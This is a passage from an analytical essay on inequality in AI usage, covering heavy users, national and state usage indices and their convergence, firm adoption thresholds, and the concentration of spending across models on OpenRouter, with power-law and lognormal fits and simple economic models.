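Polls like these cannot show a heavy tail, because someone who uses AI every day has only seven times as many active days as someone who uses it once a week. Larger differences have to come from how much people use AI on each active day, or from how long they keep using it.

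Counting active days over a longer period runs into the same ceiling. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied people who appeared on Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. The number of people active on x days followed a power law with an exponential cutoff, which means that it was proportional to

x^(−a) · e^(−λx),

where a and λ are positive constants. The power dominates when x is small, but the exponential eventually makes the curve fall faster than any power law. Some cutoff is unavoidable here, since the period had only 183 days.

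Researchers without access to company records often use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Copilot and found that WildChat users most resembled the most active Copilot users. Programming accounted for 14.5% of conversations among WildChat's least active users, compared with 5.1% among Copilot's least active users. WildChat also contains many near-identical prompts that appear to come from software. A WildChat study of inequality among users would therefore miss many of the light users who make up most of the population.

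### The share of the heaviest users

Users differ much more in the number of tokens they consume than in the number of days they use AI. In *The asymmetry of token consumption*, Hollick analysed four weeks of data from Cursor, an AI tool for writing software. The top 10% of users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens. On average, a user in this group consumed roughly 18 times as many tokens as a user outside it.

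Token counts overstate differences in cost because agents reread the same material many times, and providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored (cached). eWeek's *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* reports that about 85% of agents' usage is cached input, and that OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for it on one of its leading models. If an agent uses five times as many tokens as a person, and 85% of them are charged at a tenth of the price, the agent costs only about 1.2 times as much. This estimate assumes that the person pays full price for every token, and it ignores the higher price of output.

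Moore's *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (2026), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), measures spending directly from a panel of American consumer cards. The top 10% of spenders accounted for roughly half of all spending on AI. The top 1% of payers accounted for 19.5% and the bottom half for 16.6%, according to 赵's *a16z深度报告*, a Chinese account of Moore's report. *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the top 1% spent an average of $903 in August 2026. The median payer spent $25, according to *95%的人不愿为AI付费，1%的超级玩家养活AI圈* (凤凰网, 2026).

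These shares cover only people who pay. Only 4.5% of American consumers had a paid personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that August. If payers are 4.5% of consumers, the top 1% of consumers are the top 22% of payers, and interpolating between the published shares gives them about 64% of spending. Counting all consumers instead of only payers would therefore raise the top 1%'s share of the same spending from a fifth to nearly two-thirds. Consumer card data also exclude employers' purchases, which probably include much of the heaviest professional use.

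A third set of figures comes from Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied Scout, a tool that answers questions about patients' records there. Between September 2025 and August 2026, 2,635 users completed 80,465 tasks. The 527 "power users", exactly a fifth of the total, completed 59.0% of the tasks and used 61.9% of the tokens.

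Yeh and colleagues chose the 527 power users by tasks per active day, not by total tasks, and 64 of them were active on only one day. Someone who completed two tasks a day for months is therefore left out, despite completing far more tasks than a power user who did five on a single day. The 527 users with the most tasks in total must have completed at least as many as the power users did, so the true top-20% share is at least 59.0%.

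At the hospital too, some of the inequality in total tasks only reflects who had access first. About two-thirds of Scout's users began within the last 29 days of the study, after the hospital gave over 8,000 clinicians access.

### From shares to exponents

If usage follows a power law, solving the top-share formula for ζ converts the share of the largest fraction p into a Pareto exponent:

1/ζ = 1 − ln(share)/ln(p).

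The top 10% of Cursor users account for about two-thirds of tokens, so ζ is about 1.2. In the American card payment data, the top 1% of people who pay for AI account for 19.5% of spending, so ζ is about 1.55. Cursor's ζ is lower, so tokens seem more concentrated among its users than spending is among people who pay for AI.

Neither number is evidence of a power law, because the formula gives an exponent for any share between p and 1. A lognormal with a log standard deviation σ of 1.71 can match the Cursor figure equally well, but the top 1% would then have 27% of tokens, compared with 44% under the power law.

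The card data give three points on the same curve, which is enough for a rough test. The table compares the distributions' predictions for the top after each is fitted to the bottom half's share.

| American payers | Reported share | Power law, ζ = 1.35 | Lognormal, σ = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 50% | 16.6% | 16.5% | 16.6% |
| Top 10% | about 50% | 55% | 38% |
| Top 1% | 19.5% | 30% | 9% |

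The power law overestimates the top 1%'s spending and the lognormal underestimates it. This is expected because companies' price lists shape the lower half of the distribution, and spending that bunches around a few prices cannot follow a smooth curve. The published figures imply that payers in the bottom half spend about $15 a month on average, less than many standard plans cost. *Not quite mAInstream* (Bowley and Wadford, 2026) found that the share of Bank of America households paying between $21 and $40 a month for AI had risen by 50% since 2024.

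A power law may still describe the biggest spenders. The top 1% of payers account for about 39% of spending by the top 10%. Applying the formula within the top 10% gives an exponent of about 1.7. But this calculation uses both published figures for the top payers, so there is no other figure to check the exponent against.

### A model of one user's demand

Modest differences among people could produce shares like these if people choose how much AI to use. Let θ be a user's productivity with AI, which depends on the user's skill and on how much suitable work the user has. People start with their most valuable uses, so each further token is worth less than the one before. Suppose that after q tokens, one more is worth

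θ / q^(1/ε),

where ε is a positive constant. The user buys tokens until the value of one more has fallen to the price, p. Setting the two equal and solving for q gives

q = (θ/p)^ε.

ε is an elasticity, because a user with 1% more productivity buys about ε% more tokens. When ε is above 1, the choice of how much to buy stretches differences in productivity. With ε = 4, a user who is 20% more productive buys about twice as many tokens, since 1.2⁴ is 2.07.

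By the transfer rule, if productivity is Pareto with exponent k, token use is Pareto with exponent k/ε. If k is 4.8 and ε is 4, the exponent for token use is 1.2, the value for Cursor. The top 10% of users would then have 16% of total productivity but use 68% of the tokens. A lower price would multiply everyone's use by the same factor, so it would raise total use without changing the concentration.

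With ε above 1, this is Lucas's model of managers with tokens in place of workers, and it also has to assume the power law in productivity. How much choices magnify differences in productivity is uncertain too. ε is the response to price as well as to productivity, and Anthropic researchers comparing tasks within occupational groups estimated a price response of only 0.29. At that value, a user with twice the productivity would buy just 22% more tokens, so choices would shrink the differences among people. Matching Cursor's figure would then require a productivity exponent k of about 0.35, which implies a population so unequal that its average productivity is infinite. The estimate is for tasks rather than users and may be too low, so it doesn't refute the model. Token shares alone can't show whether choices magnify or shrink differences, because the shares depend only on the ratio k/ε, which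 can be the same in both cases.

### Subscriptions, limits and the hours in a day

Many consumers pay a flat monthly fee, so an extra token costs them no money. Something else must then limit their use, or the formula would make it infinite. The obvious candidate is time, because people have to write prompts and read answers. Let c be the value of the time that a token takes up. The full cost of a token is p + c, and under a flat fee it is just c, so

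q = (θ/c)^ε.

This raises everyone's use but may make it less unequal. People who are more productive with AI often also have more valuable time. If c rises in proportion to θ, the two cancel and everyone uses the same number of tokens. If c rises with the square root of θ, use depends on θ^(ε/2), and the exponent in the example doubles from 1.2 to 2.4. The top 10% would then use 26% of tokens instead of 68%.

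Spending data also hide differences in use between people who pay flat fees, because two subscribers to the same plan pay the same even if one uses it a hundred times as much. Some of the difference shows up when heavier users buy more expensive plans. Anthropic's Max plan for Claude starts at $100 a month, and 赵 reports that 7.3% of Claude's paying consumers choose it, while 1.1% of ChatGPT's choose the comparable plan. But the top 1% spend an average of $903 a month, about the price of nine Max plans at the starting rate. Most of them must be buying several products or paying by use, and according to PYMNTS they spend heavily on tools for building products. Among ordinary payers, only 13% ever buy a second AI product.

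A usage limit cuts off the tail. If token use is Pareto with an exponent of 1.2 and a company caps each user at ten times the smallest user's amount, about 6% of users reach the cap. The top 10% of users' share of tokens falls from 68% to 33%, and the top 1%'s share falls from 46% to 3.5%, because the heaviest users all consume the same amount. If users can buy more tokens beyond the cap, the tail returns, but only among those who find the extra tokens worth the price.

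The length of the day limits use even without a cap. A person who reads every answer and runs one conversation at a time can process a limited number of tokens an hour. If a typical user spends one hour a day with AI, nobody can spend more than 24 times as long. Differences in the type of work widen the range of use, but it still has a maximum as long as a person has to attend to every exchange.

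Agents weaken this limit because they can keep working while their user does something else, and one user can run several at once. Hollick found that 86.6% of Cursor's most engaged users had opened a new agent chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the 50th and 90th percentiles. The shares who had done so with at least two other agents running were 40.4% and 3.1%.

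In principle, running agents in parallel could create a power law even among users who do not differ much. Suppose that supervising one agent takes a fraction f of a person's attention, so they can run 1/f agents at once. Someone whose agents each need six minutes an hour can run 10, and someone whose agents each need three minutes can run 20. If f is evenly distributed among users between 0 and 1, the chance of being able to run more than N agents is the chance that f is below 1/N, which is 1/N. This is Zipf's law, even though f is not heavy-tailed. The reasoning resembles Geerolf's account of managers whose workers rarely need help, and it has the same weakness, since it requires some users whose agents need almost no attention.

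The data from Cursor do not show anything so extreme yet. They count anyone who ran agents in parallel at least once in four weeks, and even among the most engaged users, most never started a chat while two others were running. If a heavy user runs three agents while everyone else runs one, parallel use accounts for only a factor of three in a gap of about 18. The remaining factor of six must come from longer hours, longer runs or work that takes more tokens. Hollick found that token use per conversation varied widely by programming language, and that the most engaged users worked more in Rust, Go and TypeScript.

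### Lasting differences or accumulation

The demand model takes productivity as given, so heavy users use AI heavily from the start. Under random growth, some people become heavy users because they happen to find good uses for AI and build on them. The two explanations predict different usage by future heavy users in their first weeks.

Copilot's heavy users already differed from lighter users early on. To include enough of them, Hicke and Tomlinson sampled about 250 people for each number of active days from one to 49, and about 250 with 50 or more, 11,905 in all. More active people wrote more complex messages, completed more of their tasks and did more professional work. These differences were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals over time. A typical person's messages became 6% to 10% more complex, measured by sentence length, and their task completion rose by at most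 2%.

Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot use changed considerably over the six months, mostly because newcomers had different habits. The overall change looked like learning, but existing users became more fixed in their habits and tried 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task in the last quarter of their active days than in the first.

This is the best evidence for lasting differences, but the study mostly measured how people used Copilot, not whether their total use grew. It also dates from 2024, when about half or more of Copilot conversations were simple factual queries, which leave users little room to improve. People who direct coding agents may have more.

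Anthropic's data seem to show the opposite. In February 2026, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with more recent users. The longer-standing users' conversations were about five percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. The gap shrank to about three points when Anthropic compared conversations within the same narrow task, so part of it came from the tasks people chose. It was four points after Anthropic also adjusted for model, type of use and country. Anthropic suggests that people may be learning by doing.

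None of these adjustments addresses the main difficulty, which is that the groups contain different people. Anthropic points out that early adopters may have already been more skilled, and that the data omit people who signed up and then left. Suppose half of all new users succeed 80% of the time and the other half 60%, and neither group improves. Newcomers average 70%. If 60% of the first group and 30% of the second are still active after six months, the remaining users average 73.3%. Departures alone would produce a gap of about three points. Losing 55% of users, as in this example, is realistic, since at Duke only 46% of Scout users were still active six months after they started.

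Even if the whole gap came from learning, it would explain little of the inequality in use. If learning raised a user's success rate from 70% to 75%, an increase of about 7%, and productivity rose in proportion, token use would rise by 32% with an ε of 4, while Cursor's heaviest tenth use about 18 times as much as everyone else.

Random growth alone also looks too slow to explain Cursor's figure. If users started with equal consumption, and each user's consumption changed by a random percentage every month with a standard deviation of 30%, it would take about 33 months to reach the lognormal spread that matches the figure. Coding agents have been in wide use for less time than that, although larger monthly changes would shorten the time needed.

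If each person's usage swings widely, heavy use may be mostly temporary. Suppose a random tenth of users has a big project each month and uses 18 times as many tokens as each of the other users. The top 10% in any month would use two-thirds of the tokens. But different people would have projects at different times, so the top 10% over a whole year would use only about 21%. A four-week figure like Cursor's could be the same whether the top users changed every month or stayed the same. Duke's power users were more persistent than in this example, with a median of seven active days compared with three for other users. Still, 64 of them were active on only one day, so intense use doesn't always last.

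The tail of AI spending has also become heavier, because spending at the top has grown by a much larger percentage than spending in the middle. Hill, in *What Link data tells us about AI spending*, analysed customers of Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Between December 2025 and March 2026, monthly AI spending by the top 10% rose 96%, from $183 to $359, while spending at the 50th percentile rose 20%, from $60 to $72.

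In the demand model, better agents could have this effect by raising ε. If agents can take on a user's less obvious tasks, the value of further tokens falls more slowly, and the most productive users gain the most from using more. It is less clear that the same individuals' spending grew faster than everyone else's. Hill describes the top 10% as a single cohort, but if Link sorts customers by spending each month, March's top 10% may include many people who spent little in December and then started a large project.

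## AI usage across countries, states and firms

Anthropic also records roughly where each conversation with Claude takes place, using internet addresses. National totals depend heavily on population. In August 2025 the United States accounted for 21.6% of usage and India for 7.2%, the two largest shares, although people in India use Claude far less on average. Appel and colleagues therefore introduced the Anthropic AI Usage Index:

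index = share of Claude usage / share of working-age population,

where working age means 15 to 64. A country with an index of 2 uses Claude twice as much as its population alone would predict.

In August 2025 the index ranged from 0.01 to 7.00 among countries with any recorded usage. Israel ranked first, and the United States scored 3.62, Germany 1.84, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. By February 2026 Singapore had overtaken Israel, the United States was fifth and Australia was seventh with 4.1, according to Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026). The latest ranking puts Australia first, with more than six times the usage expected from its population (Tarre 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*). Part of this rise may come from a change in Anthropic's sampling method in the same edition.

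### What income explains

People in richer countries use Claude more. Appel and colleagues found that 1% more GDP per working-age person goes with about 0.7% more usage per person, so a country with ten times the GDP per working-age person would have about five times the usage per person (10^0.7).

They plotted this relationship on logarithmic axes and described it in a caption as "highlighting a power law distribution", which confuses the relationship between two quantities with the distribution of one of them. A straight line on such a plot shows a constant elasticity, however either quantity is distributed. If income were lognormal across countries, an elasticity of 0.7 would make usage lognormal too.

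If income per person were Pareto with exponent k, the transfer rule and an income elasticity of 0.7 would make usage per person Pareto with exponent k/0.7, or about 1.43k. A higher exponent means less inequality, so income differences alone would make usage per person more equal than income.

Income alone therefore can't explain the full range of the index. The highest value is 700 times the lowest, and at an elasticity of 0.7, income could produce that ratio only if the richest country's income were more than 11,000 times the poorest's, far wider than any actual gap. The lowest values are based on very few conversations, but some better-measured countries also have usage that clearly doesn't match their income. Israel's index was almost twice that of the United States, which is richer. Kuwait, a wealthy oil exporter, was in the bottom quarter with Ghana and Rwanda.

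Appel and colleagues suggest several other causes, including internet access, regulation, trust in AI and the number of people in office jobs. Some of these are correlated with income, so the 0.7 may partly measure their effects.

The published figures also allow a rough check for a power law, though this check is not Anthropic's. Appel and colleagues divided countries into tiers and reported the number of countries and the range of the index in each. These counts and ranges give the index at a few ranks, and the slope between neighbouring points on a rank–size plot gives a local exponent.

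| Ranks, August 2025 | Index at those ranks | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 37 | 7.00 to 1.84 | 2.7 |
| 37 to 72 | 1.84 to 0.89 | 0.9 |
| 72 to 111 | 0.89 to 0.37 | 0.5 |

A power law would have the same exponent in every row. Here the exponent rises more than fivefold, so the curve bends sharply. Even a lognormal is too heavy at the top, since one that matches the 37th and 72nd countries would typically put the leading country at about 18, while Israel, the actual leader, had 7. Usage per person is very uneven across countries, but its distribution shows no sign of a heavy upper tail.

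### American states and their workers

Within the United States, Washington, D.C. had the highest index in August 2025, at 3.82 relative to the national average. Utah followed with 3.78 and California with 2.13, while the lowest state had 0.21. Usage rose by 1.8% for each 1% increase in GDP per person, faster than it did across countries, so differences in income would produce proportionally larger differences in usage. But income explained less than half of the variation. Washington's figure is also inflated because many people who work there live in neighbouring states, so their output and their conversations at work count towards the city, but they are not part of its population.

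People's occupations predict usage better. In data from November 2025, Appel and colleagues found that the share of workers in computer and mathematical occupations accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation in the index across states. Usage was also higher in states where the overall mix of occupations was closer to the mix of tasks people bring to Claude. This is the clearest evidence in the geographic data that lasting differences are a cause of uneven usage.

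The size of the effect is less clear. Appel and colleagues report that each 1% increase in the share of technical workers goes with 0.36% more usage. If that were an elasticity, a state with twice the share would have only 28% more usage. For the share to account for two-thirds of the variation in usage, many states would need nearly four times the typical share of technical workers, or only a quarter of it. Actual differences are much smaller. The figure makes more sense as the effect of one percentage point, so that a rise from 3% to 4% of the workforce would go with roughly 40% more usage.

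Australia shows a similar pattern on a small scale. New South Wales has an index of 1.20 relative to the country, and the Northern Territory has 0.12. Income doesn't predict which states and territories use Claude most. Western Australia has the highest output per person but an index of only 0.68, probably because much of its output comes from mining. With only eight states and territories, though, a moderate link with income could easily go undetected.

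### Are the states converging?

Between August and November 2025, the Gini coefficient for usage per person across American states fell from 0.37 to 0.32. Appel and colleagues point out that if it kept falling by 0.05 every three months, it would reach zero in roughly two years.

They also fitted a model in which each state closes a fixed fraction of its gap every quarter:

ln(index next quarter) = β · ln(index now).

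The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a state with average usage stays at the average. With β below 1, states above the average fall towards it and those below rise. The logarithmic gap halves every ln(0.5)/ln(β) quarters.

Appel and colleagues use β = 0.99 as a benchmark because it roughly matches how slowly important technologies spread in the twentieth century. The half-life is then 69 quarters, or about 17 years. A state's index of 2 would fall to 1.4 after 17 years and 1.1 after 50.

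The simplest estimate for Claude was 0.77, which gives a half-life of eight months. In these forecasts, "equal" usage means that 90% of the gap has closed, which would take a little over two years at that rate.

Temporary fluctuations can make such an estimate too low. A state that had an unusually busy week in August would probably look closer to average in November even if nothing lasting had changed. If such fluctuations made up 23% of the variance in August, the estimate would be 0.77 even with no real convergence. Random sampling of conversations adds too little error to do that, but a few very heavy users or some automated traffic could distort a small state's figure. Appel and colleagues excluded Wyoming from the November data because much of its traffic was abusive.

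To reduce this problem, they used only the part of August's usage that each state's mix of occupations predicts, since that mix does not depend on one week's fluctuations. The estimates rose to between 0.86 and 0.89, and at that rate 90% of the gap would close in four to five years. In effect, these estimates mean that the link between occupations and usage weakened by 11% to 14% between the two samples. The forecast of equal usage assumes that the link will keep weakening until it disappears. If programmers always use Claude more than drivers do, states with many programmers will stay above average, and each state will converge on its own level instead of a common one.

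The fall in the Gini coefficient is separate evidence that the states moved closer together. Steady random noise can produce a β below 1 while overall inequality stays the same, but it can't make the Gini coefficient fall. If the index is lognormal, a fall from 0.37 to 0.32 means the standard deviation of log usage shrank by 14%, which agrees with the corrected estimates.

Appel and colleagues used these results to forecast equal usage in two to five years, but warned that they had only three months of data. After another three months, Anthropic extended the forecast to five to nine years, which corresponds to a β of about 0.89 to 0.94 under the same 90% criterion. The states were still converging, but more slowly. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the top five states' share of per-person usage, weighting states equally, fell from 30% to 24%, compared with about 10% under complete equality.

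### Are countries converging?

The Gini coefficient for countries, by contrast, hardly changed between August and November 2025 and had risen slightly by February 2026. From November to February, the top 20 countries' share of population-adjusted usage rose from 45% to 48%.

This data covers only one company's product, Claude, which people in some countries can't use. Microsoft instead estimates the share of working-age people who have used any generative AI product, using data from its own software adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. The table combines 2025 figures from Microsoft (2026), first-quarter figures from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, and second-quarter figures from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft uses "Global North" and "Global South" to mean, broadly, richer and poorer countries.

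| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap between North and South as widening, which is true in percentage points. The ratio of their adoption rates has barely changed, because adoption grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South over the whole period. The convergence model compares logarithms, so a constant ratio means a β of 1. Like Anthropic's figures, Microsoft's therefore show that poorer countries are not catching up, but Microsoft's give little sign that they are falling behind proportionally.

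The two measures disagree more about individual countries. The United States is only 21st in Microsoft's ranking, with 33.0% of working-age people using AI in the second quarter of 2026, while the United Arab Emirates leads with more than 70%. In Anthropic's February ranking, the United States was fifth and the Emirates weren't in the top seven. A country's Claude usage per person is the product of three factors:

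share of people who use AI × share of those who use Claude × conversations per Claude user.

Microsoft measures only the first factor, adoption. U.S. adoption is about 1.8 times the world average, but the country's Claude index in February was at least 4.1, since it ranked above Australia. The other two factors must together more than double the U.S. figure, unless the gap arises because the two averages cover different countries. Because adoption can't exceed 100%, a ranking like Microsoft's can't have a heavy tail, however unequal the amounts of usage are.

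Other sources don't settle whether countries are converging. Mollins, Descubes and colleagues (2026), in *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, estimated visits to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from web traffic. The average share of the population using these chatbots in the countries covered rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. In Singapore, already the leader, it rose from 36% to 63%, so Singapore's lead over the average grew even in proportional terms. But these estimates come from a commercial panel and are less reliable for small countries.

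OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that countries with low ChatGPT use are catching up. In the second quarter of 2026, usage per person grew faster in parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania than elsewhere, and Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed most in the ranking. Changes in rank are weak evidence of convergence, because whenever a ranking changes, some countries rise and others fall. Still, ChatGPT and Claude may be at different stages of adoption. ChatGPT has more than a billion users, while Claude's users in low-adoption countries are still mostly early adopters doing technical work. In August 2025, coding made up over half of Claude usage in India, compared with about a third worldwide.

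### Why convergence does not produce a power law

The convergence model is the opposite of Gibrat's law, under which growth does not depend on size. Here the places furthest ahead grow most slowly. Suppose that random shocks also hit each state every quarter, with variance s². If V is the variance of log usage across states, then

V next quarter = β²V + s².

Under Gibrat's law β is 1 and the variance never settles, as with cities that have no floor. With β below 1, the variance settles where the shocks add as much as convergence removes:

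V = s²/(1 − β²).

If β is 0.89 and a typical shock is 10%, the standard deviation of log usage settles at 0.22, so most states end up within about a fifth of the average. Convergence limits the spread, but continuing shocks keep the states from becoming exactly equal. Under Gibrat's law, without convergence, the same shocks would give initially equal states a standard deviation of 1.4 after 50 years.

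If the shocks to log usage follow a bell curve, the resulting distribution is lognormal, which has no power-law tail. In the model of cities with a floor, a city far above the average has the same expected growth as one slightly above it, so the exponent is the same throughout the tail. In the usage model, the pull back toward the average gets stronger the further usage rises above it, so the local exponent keeps rising.

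It is still unclear whether countries follow Gibrat's law. Microsoft's stable ratio between two large groups of countries is consistent with the law, and a slowly rising Gini coefficient would be too. But a year or so of data is too little to distinguish proportional growth from slow convergence or divergence. For example, with β = 0.99, a country's logarithmic gap would shrink by only 4% in a year.

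### Why usage by firms may be even more concentrated

In 2025, 20.2% of firms in the OECD countries with available data reported using AI, according to the OECD (2026). A firm that pays for one chat subscription and a firm that builds AI into all its operations each count once, so the figure is a poor measure of how unequal usage is.

The size of firms probably matters because some costs of adoption are fixed. Appel and colleagues suggest that many firms will have to modernise their data and reorganise their work before a model has the information it needs for complex tasks. Let F be the yearly cost of doing this, v the yearly gain per worker after paying for the usage itself, and n the number of workers. The firm adopts AI if vn is greater than F, which means that

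n > F/v.

If F is $50,000 and v is $500, only firms with more than 100 workers adopt AI. If all adopters use the same amount per worker, usage is proportional to size above this threshold and zero below it. The largest firms then have a higher share of AI usage than of workers, because firms below the threshold employ some workers but use no AI.

When firm sizes are already very unequal, adoption by only the larger firms increases concentration modestly. With a Pareto exponent of 1.06, as in Axtell's data, the largest 1% of firms have 77% of the workers and the largest 20% have 91%. If only the largest 20% adopt, the largest 1% of all firms have about 84% of the usage. The exponent in the upper tail remains 1.06.

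Lower fixed costs would therefore increase the number of adopters much more than the amount of usage. If F fell by half, the threshold would drop from 100 workers to 50 and about twice as many firms would adopt, but the number of workers in adopting firms would rise by only 4%. With the thinner tail that Kondo and colleagues estimate, which has an exponent of 1.25, the number of workers would rise by 19%. The official adoption rate could rise rapidly while total usage, and the largest firms' share of it, barely changed.

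All this assumes that usage per worker does not fall with firm size. If it rose with size at an elasticity of 0.1, total usage would be proportional to n^1.1, and the exponent would drop from 1.06 to 0.96. If it fell with size at an elasticity of 0.2, for example because small software companies use AI heavily, the exponent would be 1.33, and usage among adopters would be less concentrated than employment. Fixed costs also matter less for an ordinary chat subscription, which even a one-worker firm can buy, than for software that connects a model to a company's own records through the API. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need data on AI spending or tokens by firm size, not just the share of firms that use AI.

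## AI usage across models and providers

If most firms and consumers who adopt AI choose the best model, its developer could become a superstar in Rosen's sense and earn far more than rivals whose models are almost as good. But Rosen's account fits AI only partly, because every answer takes computing power, while another copy of a recording costs almost nothing.

### What OpenRouter records

The best public data on these choices come from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to more than 400 models through a single API. A buyer can switch models by changing one line of code and pays the developer's listed price per token plus a small fee.

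Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used OpenRouter's records of 380 trillion tokens from January 2024 to April 2026 to test whether shares that rise and fall with AI usage earn higher returns. The most exposed fifth of American shares returned 0.6% a week more than the least exposed fifth, though over only two years. An appendix shows how usage and spending were divided among models.

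OpenRouter handled an estimated 2% or so of the world's tokens in May 2026, about 100 trillion a month out of 5,000 to 7,000 trillion. Its volume had reached 164 trillion a week by October, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). Its share may have risen since May, although usage elsewhere was also growing fast.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who want to be able to switch models, and the average account has used more than five. OpenRouter's data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude through the official app. The data therefore describe the buyers most likely to leave a model when a better or cheaper one appears.

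### Tokens spread out while spending concentrates

Economists usually measure the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl index,

H = Σ s_i²,

where s_i is the percentage share of seller i. A monopoly has an H of 100², or 10,000, and ten equal sellers have an H of 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by H therefore gives the number of equal sellers that would produce the same concentration. Squaring gives large shares most of the weight, so the index says little about the small sellers.

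Borri and colleagues calculated the index for individual model versions and for the companies that develop them. The last column converts their latest figures into the number of equal-sized sellers that would give the same index.

| OpenRouter | H, January 2024 | H, April 2026 | Change | Equal sellers, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions, by tokens | 1,058 | 333 | −68% | 30 |
| Versions, by dollars | 976 | 959 | −2% | 10 |
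| Companies, by tokens | 1,509 | 1,117 | −26% | 9 |
| Companies, by dollars | 1,996 | 3,436 | +72% | 3 |

Usage became more evenly spread among companies, but spending became much more concentrated. The largest share, in percent, must be between H/100 and √H, so one company received between 34% and 59% of all spending in April 2026. No company had more than 33% of the tokens.

Both changes can happen together because prices differ so much. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for 48% of tokens in April 2026 but only 15% of spending. Closed models, which are available only through their developers or licensed hosts, accounted for the rest. These shares imply that a token from a closed model cost about five times as much on average as one from an open-weight model.

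Suppose an expensive company charges five times as much per token as its rivals. At first it sells 10% of the tokens, and three cheap companies sell 30% each. Later it sells 25%, and five cheap companies sell 15% each. H, measured in tokens, falls from 2,800 to 1,750 because more companies now sell the cheap tokens. Measured in dollars, it rises from about 2,650 to 4,190 because the expensive company's share of spending grows from 36% to 63%.

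Similarly, closed models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 16% to 52%, while their price relative to open-weight models fell slightly, from 5.8 times to 5.2 times. So spending became concentrated because buyers moved more of their work to expensive models, not because the price gap widened. Meanwhile, usage of the cheaper open-weight models became less concentrated. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, found that two DeepSeek models had over half of all open-weight tokens in late 2024. A year later, no open-weight model had more than about 25%.

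Buyers have good reason to use both the best models and cheaper ones. Suppose a task costs $1 with the best model, which succeeds 90% of the time, and 20 cents with a cheap one, which succeeds 80% of the time. The better model is worth the extra 80 cents only if success is worth more than $8. A company would then use the better model to repair important software and the cheap one for routine translation. For the same reason, the largest firms hire the best managers.

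A few early customers could have determined the comparison's first figures, because OpenRouter handled only 11.4 billion tokens in the first week of 2024, less than a thousandth of its volume in April 2026. The change in the companies' index for tokens is also small enough that choosing different weeks might alter it.

### Leading companies with short-lived models

Spending is also concentrated among model versions, but no single version dominates. Zhang and colleagues report that the ten largest versions accounted for 88% of paid revenue in the median week. Ten equal versions with that combined share would give an H of 774 on their own, not far below the 959 that Borri and colleagues found. If the top ten also had 88% in April 2026, the largest version had at most 22% of spending.

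This is hard to reconcile with a power law. Zhang and colleagues' panel has about 110 products in an average week. For the top ten to have 88% of the revenue under a power law, ζ would have to be about 0.6, and the largest product would then have nearly half. The test is rough because the figures come from different sources and weeks, but the gap between 22% and nearly half is wide.

The leaders also change quickly. The typical frontier version (one among the most capable 10% when it appears) loses half its revenue share within 12 weeks of its launch period. After a year, it has about 4% of its early share left. Zhang and colleagues attribute four-fifths of the loss to newer versions from rival companies. The older version doesn't get worse, and its price rarely changes.

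In the simplest form of their demand model, a version's share is proportional to

e^(βk),

where k is its capability and β measures how strongly buyers respond to capability, with price and other features held fixed. If rivals' capability grows by g a year, an unchanged version loses share at a rate of βg. The estimated rate of decline is 3.2 log points a year. A version that is a month behind an otherwise identical rival therefore has about 77% of the rival's share (e^(−3.2/12)). Buyers' choices turn small differences in capability into large differences in revenue, but new releases keep changing which version is ahead.

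A simple calculation, not taken from either paper, shows how much concentration this ageing can produce. Suppose a strong version appears every four weeks, all versions start with the same share, and each version's share halves every 12 weeks. Each version then has 79% of the share of the next newer one. The newest has 21% of revenue, the top ten have 90%, and H is about 1,150. These figures are close to the real ones, even though all versions in the calculation are equally successful at launch. The distribution isn't a power law, because the share falls by a fixed percentage with each step down the ranking. Under a power law, it would fall by a fixed percentage each time the rank doubled.

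Borri and colleagues list major releases by five leading developers, which came about four weeks apart on average. But Zhang and colleagues count 62 frontier versions in about two years, or roughly one every two weeks. At that rate, the top ten would have a combined share of only about 65%, and differences among versions would have to explain the remaining concentration.

The rate of decline also depends on the task. A frontier version's share of tokens halves in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play. In translation it does not decline, perhaps because older models already do the work well enough.

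If AI has superstars, they are companies that keep producing successful models, because companies keep their positions much longer than individual model versions do. Borri and colleagues found that only 35% of the ten versions with the highest spending were still in the top ten 12 weeks later, compared with 80% of the top ten companies. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries into its next versions loses value at 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, about a fifth as fast as a single version does.

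### Why close substitutes limit a superstar's reward

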